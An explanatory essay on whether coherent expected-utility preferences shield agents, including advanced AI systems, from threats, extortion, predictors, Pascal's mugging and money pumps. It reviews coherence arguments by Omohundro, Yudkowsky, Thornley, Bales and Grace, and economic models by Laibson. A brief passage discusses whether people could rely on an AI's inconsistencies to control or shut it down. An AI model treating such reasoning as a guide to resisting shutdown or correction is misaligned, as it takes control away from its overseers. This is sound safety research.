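The last condition matters because a secret commitment deters nobody. In the example, paying costs $40. Suppose a public commitment to refuse deters some fraction *d* of threats, and the remaining threateners carry out half of theirs. The commitment then costs the agent (1 − *d*) × $50 per threat on average, which is less than $40 if it deters more than one threat in five. If it deters none, the agent loses $50 on average instead of $40.

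The agent maximises expected utility both before and after such a change, and its beliefs can stay the same. The change is in what the agent wants and what others know about it, so consistent preferences do not determine whether it pays.

The ability to change its own utility function can also hurt an agent. Miller and colleagues point out that others may trust the reputation of such an agent less. They also expect that, under intense enough competition, each system would give up almost all of its original goals to influence the others. A system that began by wanting paperclips would defend itself this way, but would end up giving paperclips only a small weight.

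### Bargaining power

In the ultimatum game, two parties can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. One makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If the proposer offers the agent $1, the agent accepts because $1 is better than nothing, and the proposer keeps the other $99.

Unlike the victim of a money pump, the agent ends up a dollar richer, but it gains very little from a deal that could not have happened without it.

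If the agent could get $30 from another partner, it would refuse $1, and the proposer would have to offer at least $30. The agent could also get more by committing in advance. If the proposer knew that the agent was bound to refuse anything below $40, the proposer's best offer would be $40. But if the proposer had already bound itself to offer no more than $1, the agent would have to refuse, and both would get nothing.

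Someone who resents unfair offers might do better than the test agent if the proposer knows about the resentment. A person can prefer no money to an insulting share and still satisfy all four axioms.

### Extortion in a repeated game

In the ultimatum game, the proposer has an advantage because only the proposer can make an offer. A player can also gain an advantage in a game whose rules treat both players the same.

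In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual scores, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players end up with 1 each. Over many rounds, each can respond to what the other did before, which makes cooperation possible.

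Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy would let one player of the repeated game enforce an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that such strategies exist. Call the players X and Y. X wants its surplus, meaning its average score above the 1 point from mutual defection, to be three times Y's:

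(X's average − 1) = 3 × (Y's average − 1)

X needs to remember only the last round, and cooperates in the next with a probability that depends on which of the four possible outcomes just occurred. Press and Dyson use matrix algebra to find the right probabilities, but there is a shorter derivation.

1. After each round, take X's probability of cooperating next time. Subtract 1 if X has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. Call the result X's adjustment.
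2. Over a long game, the adjustments must average zero. Counting X's acts of cooperation from the second round gives practically the same share as counting them from the first.
3. X chooses its probabilities so that the adjustment after each round is proportional to (X's score − 1) − 3 × (Y's score − 1) in that round.
4. Since the adjustments average zero, this quantity must also average zero. X's average surplus is therefore three times Y's, whatever Y does.

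The table gives the strategy that results when X divides the quantity in step 3 by 26. Any divisor of 13 or more would keep the probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Last round | X's score | Y's score | Quantity in step 3 | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
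| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Y can still affect how much both players get. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating for good and both average 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 7/11 × 3 = 1.91, while X averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73. Y's surplus is 0.91 and X's is 2.73. This is the most Y can get against X's strategy, so a Y that maximises its expected score will always cooperate. X then averages more than the 3 points it would get if both always cooperated.

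X can demand a higher multiple, but its own returns diminish.

| Multiple that X enforces | X's average if Y always cooperates | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | approaches 4.33 | approaches 1.00 |

At very high multiples, Y gains almost nothing by cooperating, so X has to leave it some reason to do so.

A Y that doesn't know X's strategy may still learn to comply by trial and error. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score against an X enforcing a multiple of 5. In every run, the opponent ended up giving X the maximum. They have not proved that this must always happen, but they did prove that a longer memory would not help Y, because any long-memory strategy gives the same scores against X as some strategy with a memory as short as X's.

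If Y realises that X might change its strategy, Y can defect until X offers better terms, which turns the game into a kind of ultimatum game. Y loses 0.91 points a round by doing this, while X loses 2.73. But X must be paying attention. Press and Dyson note that resistance is futile if X has set its strategy and is no longer watching the game. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation, and the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortionate computer players could also control the division of rewards against people.

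A player can also use a related strategy to fix the opponent's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does. If both players know this, they could agree to set each other's score at 3, and neither would then gain by defecting.

### An opponent that predicts the agent

Some exploiters need only a rough idea of what the agent will choose. Their schemes depend on how the agent calculates expected utility, and decision theorists disagree about how it should. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice would cause, while one that follows evidential decision theory also treats its choice as evidence about things it cannot affect.

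The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise it is empty. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already inside. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, since that choice is good evidence that the million is there.

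The causal reasoner may miss out on a fortune in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't lose money it already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that does make it lose money. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

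Whichever box the buyer takes, it is empty with a probability of 75%. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and an evidential reasoner declines. A causal reasoner calculates differently:

1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1, and a purchase of box 2. They add up to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money if she predicted no purchase or a purchase of box 2, so its probability of containing money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, the probability is p₀ + p₁.
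3. Together these come to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of 0.5 or more.
4. That box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50. It costs $1, so the buyer takes it.

The causal reasoner buys a box whatever coherent probabilities it assigns to the seller's prediction. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

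Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and kept its money.

They call this a Dutch book. A proper Dutch book does not allow the seller to know more than the buyer, but they argue that a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller need never look inside. The buyer's preferences can satisfy all four axioms and its probabilities can be coherent, so the problem is the rule that connects its choices to their expected results. It is debatable whether such a buyer counts as formally immune, but making its preferences and beliefs more consistent would not prevent the loss.

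The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The causal reasoner values at least one box at $1.05 or more and buys it for $1. On average, that box contains 0.45 × $2.10, or about 94 cents. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

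The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller cannot predict the coin, the box the buyer chooses contains $3 half the time, and the buyer makes $0.50 on average. But a seller who can see that the buyer is about to toss a coin could empty both boxes.

The buyer could avoid the certain loss by committing on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday, if it could make itself keep to the plan. This would not help a buyer that had no chance to commit before the sale. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes a similar limit in Newcomb's problem, where a causal reasoner would choose to rewrite its code so that it took one box, but still takes both if it faces the boxes without having done so.

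The buyer could also consider several sets of probabilities instead of settling on one, and judge each option by the least favourable set. Since either box could well be empty, it would buy neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that causal decision theory needs a substantial change of this sort, unless one abandons its central principle.

Evidential decision theory has weaknesses of its own. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has its source code. He sends the system a message asking for, say, $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay him, or there is a scandal and it will not.

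An evidential reasoner that receives this message treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The researcher can therefore send his message in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal. An agent that pays loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent that he knows would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. Switching from causal to evidential reasoning would protect an agent from the box seller but expose it to the researcher.

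### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

An exploiter can also succeed with a promise that the victim hardly believes. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises Blaise Pascal that, if he hands over his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with a reward. Pascal maximises expected utility and values happy days of life, counting twice as many days as twice as good, with no upper limit.

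At first, Pascal sensibly resists. He thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would bring back 2,000 times as much. As the promise grows, Pascal's confidence falls quickly enough to make the deal unattractive.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them, and will use them to keep his promise, at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The deal has an expected value of 1,000 ÷ 10 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

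Pascal is a consistent expected utility maximiser. He loses his wallet because his utility has no upper limit and because he does not lower his probability to match as the promised reward grows. If he valued no reward at more than a million happy days, the mugger's promise would be worth at most one ten-billionth of a day to him. He would then keep his wallet, and his preferences would still be consistent.

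Bales considers a related weakness in agents that violate continuity. Suppose an AI system assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and would pay just as much to remove a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the system pays a fixed price for an arbitrarily small benefit but is not certain to be worse off.

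He doubts that an adversary could easily profit from it. If someone promised the system infinite value for £100, the system would have to compare that offer with other ways of using £100 to promote infinite value. One of those is probably better, because the person could well be lying.

Bales's reply works better against infinite promises than against Bostrom's mugger. If every option offers some chance of the same infinite reward, the agent should choose the most probable, and a bigger promise adds nothing. But the mugger offers Pascal finite rewards, so a bigger promise can still change which option is best. Pascal might find a charity that is ten times as likely as the mugger to produce 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but the mugger could respond by promising 100 times as many. Unless Pascal's confidence in the mugger then falls enough, the mugger's offer again has the higher expected value.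 Even an agent that escapes the mugger this way may spend all its money on some other remote chance.

In some versions of Pascal's mugging, the mugger threatens to torture huge numbers of simulated people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can handle this threat by committing in advance to ignore blackmail. That commitment doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward.

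Later papers continue the dialogue. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities when planning to avoid future muggings. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities that an everyday action will affect it, which makes the offer harder to dismiss as nonsense.

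### What each defence requires

| Method | Possible defence | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Treat the offer as bad news | Knowledge of how often such offers come from informed people |
| False information | Discount evidence that is easy to fake | Knowledge of how common fakes are |
| Threats | Commit to refusing | A commitment that others can see and believe |
| Bargaining power | Go elsewhere, or commit to a minimum share | Another option, or a visible commitment |
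| Extortion in a repeated game | Withhold cooperation until the terms improve | An opponent who is watching, and the means to bear the losses |
| Prediction | Randomise, commit to a plan, or use another decision rule | Unpredictability, self-control, or a rule without the same weakness |
| Enormous promises | Limit the value of any reward, or find a better use for the money | A suitable utility function, or knowledge of the alternatives |

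Consistency helps an agent most when the other party has better information or gives it false information. The agent has to revise its beliefs correctly to work out what an offer or a certificate implies, although its conclusion will be only as accurate as the estimates it starts with. Consistency helps much less in a negotiation. Someone with no other source of income can reason perfectly and still have to accept an employer's terms.

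Consistency can even make an exploiter's task easier, because a consistent agent has an exact limit on what it will pay. A threatener who knows that the test agent sees a 50% chance of losing $100 also knows that it will pay $49 and refuse to pay $51. He would have to guess the limit of someone who sometimes pays out of fear and sometimes refuses out of anger.

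## Would pressure to perform well remove exploitable preferences?

Some writers on AI expect advanced systems to develop consistent preferences, even though such preferences would still leave them open to fraud, threats and hard bargaining. They reason that inconsistent preferences waste resources, and that the pressures that make a system capable will also remove this waste. If they are right, highly capable AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers even if nobody designs them to.

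### The argument from avoiding exploitation

In an early version of this argument, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would represent their goals as utility functions and try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position. Omohundro uses "exploited" for any loss of resources that brings no compensating benefit by the agent's own values, so he would count this loss even if nobody profited from it.

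Omohundro points out that competitors in a market, or rival species in evolution, put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI system could examine its own design for every weakness, including those nobody has found yet. He expects it to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Much of the later disagreement is about that condition.

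The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Arbital, 2015), where an agent spends $150 on taxi rides around a similar circle. The agent might notice the waste and change its behaviour, its programmers might notice and fix it, or a training process might favour systems that kept their money. These corrections require only that someone care about the $150, not that anyone know decision theory or object to irrationality as such.

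The argument also has to cover agents whose preferences violate the other axioms. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky adapts a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A the first time and B the second, but no utilities are consistent with both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A the first time means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Choosing B the second time means that 0.45 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides shows that 0.9 × u($5 million) is greater than u($1 million), which contradicts the first choice. The pattern violates independence because the second choice is the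 same as the first, except for an added 50% chance of getting nothing whichever option is chosen.

Yudkowsky turns this into a pump with a switch that starts at A:

1. Before the coin toss, the agent faces the second choice, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. If the coin lands heads, it gets nothing and has wasted a penny.
3. If the coin lands tails, it now faces the first choice, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

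Leaving the switch alone would have been better either way. An agent with foresight would refuse to pay the first penny because it would know it would later reverse the switch, so this version works only on agents that don't look ahead.

Bales sets out the whole argument as three premises, and each needs something that the examples do not supply.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An agent that violates any of the four axioms is formally exploitable. | A money pump for each axiom that works on advanced AI |
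| Advanced AI will not be formally exploitable. | Full immunity that is worth what it costs |
| Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict it. | Some limit on what the system might want |

### The theorems behind the first premise

Yudkowsky writes that a large family of theorems all lead to expected utility, though he adds that his own examples are not proofs. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed the theorems people usually cite. He found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and not better in any way.

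The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if the agent satisfies the four axioms. It does not concern losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

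No theorem establishes the premise, so it rests on money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley argues that advanced systems with incomplete preferences would have good reason to refuse anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If so, pressure to avoid losses could produce agents that follow this rule and still have incomplete preferences.

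No money pump exploits violations of continuity. Bales thinks one could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a mathematical model without it. But a model with weaker assumptions may predict less about what the system will do.

### What full immunity costs

Bales thinks the second premise would be false even if the first were true. Immunity has drawbacks, and it is also less valuable than it appears. Exploiters have to meet several conditions before they can profit, and those who can't find an inconsistency can often use fraud or force instead.

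Removing inconsistencies from a system's preferences takes resources that developers could use for other work. Bales suggests that they might do better to improve the system's understanding of the stock market than to remove the last inconsistencies. An agent that stands to lose far more to well-informed bettors than to money pumps should improve its information first. Bales allows that this tradeoff might disappear if developers had enough resources to make every improvement they wanted.

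Maximising expected utility can also take too much computation. If a system describes the world by 50 yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 13 days to evaluate a single option by brute force, and with 60 facts it would need more than 36 years. Shortcuts exist for many particular problems, but van Rooij and colleagues, whom Bales cites, argue that exact maximisation is intractable in general. They think this also rules out agents that merely behave as if they maximised expected utility, because an agent that always chose correctly would have solved the same problem.

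Bales considers it an overreaction to reject the whole argument on these grounds. A system could use a cruder description of the world, or a method that gets close to the best answer most of the time. We would then predict that advanced AI approximates an expected utility maximiser. But the cruder description leaves out things that matter, and closer approximations take more computation.

### Removing a cycle from a successor

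The remaining problem arises when one AI system helps to train the next. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 each time to swap an option for the one it prefers. To give its successor transitive preferences, it must reverse one of these three.

| Preference reversed | Successor's ranking, best first | Swap the successor now wants |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | C for A |
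| A over B | B, C, A | A for B |
| B over C | C, A, B | B for C |

Bales works through the first row. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, although the original system prefers C. If the successor pays $1, the result is worse by the original's preferences in two ways: the dollar is gone, and the original would have paid another dollar to prevent the exchange.

Suppose the successor will make this exchange ten times in the normal course of its work, and that repairing the cycle costs $20 by the original's standards. A successor that kept the cycle would lose $3 per circuit, so the repair is worthwhile only if the original expects it to complete at least seven circuits. This invented example shows why a system might knowingly leave a cycle in place.

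The successor could avoid reversing any of the original's preferences by being indifferent among all three options, but then it would share none of them. Bales also notes that his argument applies only if the original cares about the outcomes regardless of which system brings them about. If the original only wants A, B or C for itself, it has no reason to mind what its successor chooses.

The original may have an easier repair than making the preferences transitive. It could leave all three in place and train the successor to refuse the last swap in any circuit. This takes the kind of self-control that McClennen called resolute choice, but it would stop the losses. Designers who care only about losses would then have no reason to remove the cycle, and training that penalizes only losses would not push the successor to lose it.

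### Company boards and governments

Fierce competition between companies has not eliminated all exploitable ways of making decisions. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every director is consistent. Bales gives an example with three directors, whose rankings are as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
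| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Bales makes a similar point about democracies. Successive governments can have different preferences, so a country might trade Y for X under one government, Z for Y under the next and X for Z under a third. He concludes that these institutions either lose little from being exploitable or gain something that makes up for it.

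He calls this argument "handwavey", and it is weak evidence about how often anyone loses anything. It shows that a board can have cyclic preferences but not how many boards do, and directors who rank the options the same way will never produce a cycle. But majority voting has survived, which is evidence against the assumption that strong competition always removes exploitable structures.

Whether the comparison carries over to AI depends on why boards survive. Outsiders rarely know how each director ranks the options, and a director would probably object to paying a third fee to get back to the original plan. An AI system would have neither protection if it made thousands of trades an hour and an adversary had its source code. If boards survive because voting has other benefits, the comparison is closer, because a system built from several competing components might survive with cyclic preferences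 for the same reason.

A cycle can also matter when nobody runs a money pump. Suppose the board holds two votes, with the winner of the first going up against the remaining option. If the first vote is X against Y, Z wins. If it is Y against Z, X wins, and if it is Z against X, Y wins. A chair who knows the directors' rankings can get any of the three by choosing the order of the votes, without taking any money from the company.

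Bales also raises the possibility that greater intelligence makes consistency harder. He cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who reports that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, while humans violate them. This is possibly because intelligent agents draw finer distinctions. An agent that can tell three options apart has only one set of three that might form a preference cycle, while an agent that can tell 100 apart has 161,700 such sets.

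### Consistent as far as a weaker observer can see

Yudkowsky agrees that perfect consistency would take too much computing, and he doesn't claim that advanced AI will achieve it. In the Arbital article, he imagines a system judging whether a mathematical claim is true. It might answer 40% when asked about the claim alone. When asked whether the claim and a certain lemma are both true, it might recognise that the lemma helps to prove the claim and answer 50%. Somebody who recorded the answers would have caught an inconsistency, because the probability that two statements are both true can't be higher than the probability of each one alone.

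The version he relies on is that people will not be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced system before it happens. If people can work out that the system will make a certain mistake, the system can work it out too, with little effort. And if the mistake is big enough for people to care about, it probably does enough damage to be worth fixing.

This claim survives most of Bales's objections about resources, because it permits any inconsistency that would take too many resources to remove. It also promises less protection, since a system that looks consistent to people may look exploitable to another AI system with more computing power. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal blog, discusses how strong the exploiter has to be. If the exploiter can see further ahead than its victim, the victim's loss is unsurprising and may have more to do with the difference in ability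 than with the victim's preferences.

The logical induction criterion, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2016, makes this kind of relative standard precise. It treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical claims as market prices and tests them against every trading strategy a computer can carry out within a certain limit on running time. The reasoner passes if no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The traders need not exist. A reasoner can pass even if its prices are inconsistent at a particular moment, and a trader with more computing power than the limit allows might still make large profits from it.

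Yudkowsky lists several ways his claim could fail. People might predict an inconsistency that nobody bothers to remove because it does the system no harm. A development process might produce a very capable system but still overlook a particular kind of inconsistency. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing the system from modifying itself. He advises against making AI safety depend on the assumption that advanced systems will be consistent.

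### Who would exploit a superintelligence?

The online discussion of Thornley's argument raised the practical question of who would run a money pump on a superintelligence. Humans are poor candidates if Yudkowsky is right about what they can predict. A system that priced shares inconsistently would lose money in financial markets, but it could learn to price them consistently without changing its other preferences. The most plausible exploiters are other AI systems of similar ability, so the pressure towards consistency may depend on how many such systems exist.

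In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) had already made a similar point about beliefs. He observes that an agent has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker or has a general policy against betting. It may even benefit from them by saving mental effort or making a better impression on others. He therefore sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence.

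Defenders of the original argument reply that they need only the practical claim that people shouldn't count on an advanced system having an inconsistency that would let them control it or shut it down. That could be good advice even if the system had thousands of harmless inconsistencies.

### Waste without an exploiter

Inconsistency can also waste resources when there is no exploiter. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, while a new dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three.

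Suppose the hospital could use ten such machines, and Robert pays for the transplant instead. He has spent $1 million to save one life when he could have saved 30. He could have avoided this by putting the same price on a life in both decisions. His choice results in 29 more deaths, even though no one tricked him and no one else has to gain from it.

This is a stronger reason to expect consistency than the threat of money pumps, because such choices come up all the time. Anyone who judges the hospital by how many lives it saves will see the results of bad trade-offs, as will developers who test an AI system on similar decisions. By contrast, a test may never offer an agent with cyclic preferences its three options in the order that causes a loss.

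Even here, Robert may gain more from knowledge than from consistency. His list also includes training nurses in hygiene, which would cost $10,000 and save an expected 100 lives. An administrator with perfectly consistent values who had never heard of the training would fail to save those lives, more than three times as many as Robert lost by choosing the transplant.

### A force of unknown strength

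In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a more modest conclusion than Omohundro's. She identifies three ways incentives could make AI systems more consistent. A system may have reason to reform itself, its makers may have reason to reform it, and consistent systems may outcompete inconsistent ones. She does not claim that these incentives will always have this effect.

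Her essay replies to an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which bears on Bales's third premise. Any behaviour can maximise some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground could be maximising expected utility if it valued that exact series of twitches above everything else. Bales gives the example of an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades may not be a money pump, because the agent may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two.

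Bales concludes that we can infer nothing about a system's behaviour from the fact that it "acts as if it maximises expected utility" unless we also know something about its goals. Grace replies that a system has actual preferences inside it, which may conflict even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

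In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. An assistant that really wanted its user to have both money and a good membership would have reason to change how it made these decisions, and so would its makers.

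Grace expects a reformed system to keep roughly the same goals but pursue them with less waste. She thinks this would make it more effective, and therefore somewhat more dangerous if its goals conflicted with people's. She admits that no one knows how strong these incentives are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, and still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She also says it is unclear whether an inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, a difficulty that Bales's successor example illustrates. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the incentives may not apply to systems without preferences that their own choices could thwart.

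Bales is willing to accept a claim close to Grace's. He thinks the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in situations they often encounter and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Citing Wei Dai on how Yudkowsky's claim could be false, he adds that developers improve current systems in a training environment, so we should expect consistency mostly in situations that resemble it. A system trained on thousands of purchases might compare prices almost perfectly and still have cyclic preferences about medical treatments, because no such cycle ever lowered its score.

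## Economic models of who can exploit whom

Economists argue about consumers much as Omohundro argues about AI systems. Suppose a consumer's preferences would lead her into a series of trades that made her poorer. Either such consumers go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy, or they must be rare, since people rarely make such trades. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) sets out both versions of the argument, then shows that competition between traders can prevent the loss without changing anyone's preferences.

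He begins with a simpler mistake. Someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life might be willing to pay $10 million for one. If many sellers compete, she pays the ordinary price and her mistake costs her nothing. But if she believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, he can charge her a fortune.

### A consumer who overestimates her patience

Laibson's main example is a consumer who starts with (3, 2, 1), meaning three units of some good for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3. Each day, she gives all later consumption half weight. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days, then on day 1 she ranks her options by

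ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit on a given day adds less than the one before. On day 1 she weights days 2 and 3 equally, but on day 2 she ranks what is left by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, which gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3. She is also naive about her future choices, wrongly expecting to keep weighting the two days equally.

These sums rank the options in the same order as c₁ × √(c₂ × c₃) on day 1 and c₂ × √c₃ on day 2, which are easier to calculate.

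Suppose that each day a single trader can make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The trader wants to hand over as few units as possible.

1. On day 1 her bundle scores 3 × √2 = 4.24, so she will accept any other bundle with that score. Because day 1 has twice the weight of each later day, the cheapest such bundle has the form (2x, x, x). Its score is 2x², so x is 1.46. She gives up six units and gets (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), a total of 5.83.
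2. On day 2, after consuming her 2.91 units, she has 1.46 for each remaining day. Her score is now 1.46 × √1.46 = 1.76. Day 2 now has twice the weight of day 3, so the cheapest pair with that score has the form (2y, y), and y is 0.92. She accepts (1.84, 0.92).

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
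| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start. This is a money pump, which economists often call a Dutch book even when nobody places a bet. The trader has to know her preferences exactly to make the lowest offer she will accept, but nobody has to plan the whole series of trades. In Laibson's model, a different trader can make the offer each day, and each makes the most profitable offer available.

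A sophisticated consumer, who correctly predicts her own choices, avoids this exploitation. She has the same changing preferences, but she knows on day 1 that by day 2 she will trade until she has twice as much for day 2 as for day 3. She therefore accepts an offer only if she likes the bundle she will end up with, which always has the form (c₁, 2x, x). The cheapest bundle of that form that she likes as much as (3, 2, 1) is (3, 2, 1) itself, so the trader cannot profit.

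### What competition changes

Now suppose many traders compete for the naive consumer's business. Laibson's trader cares only about the total number of units, not about when they are delivered. If one trader offers her 5.83 units for her six, a rival can offer 5.9 and still make a profit. The bidding stops when she gets six units for six, in whatever combination she likes best.

On day 1 she divides her six units in proportion to the weights 1, ½ and ½, which gives (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2 she divides her remaining three units in proportion to the weights 1 and ½, which gives (2, 1). Her final consumption is (3, 2, 1), which is what she started with. She has made a trade and reversed it, and at these prices she loses nothing by doing so.

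Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand in every market, and everyone chooses what they believe is best for them from the options available. They showed that in such an equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment. Her preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of consumption on one day does not depend on how much she consumes on another. But the result holds even if her preferences change over time, and however wrong her beliefs about her future behaviour are.

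Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of Dutch books doesn't by itself distinguish consumers with standard preferences from those without. This undermines the argument that infers standard preferences from the rarity of self-impoverishing trades.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give a different condition that also protects a consumer in a market. She must buy the same things whether she is naive or sophisticated, and someone with unchanging preferences must buy them too. Laibson's consumer meets this condition. Whatever the prices, she spends half her wealth on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3. Someone with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would spend the same way and could never be pumped. A monopolist could still pump Laibson's consumer, even though the two make identical purchases at market prices.

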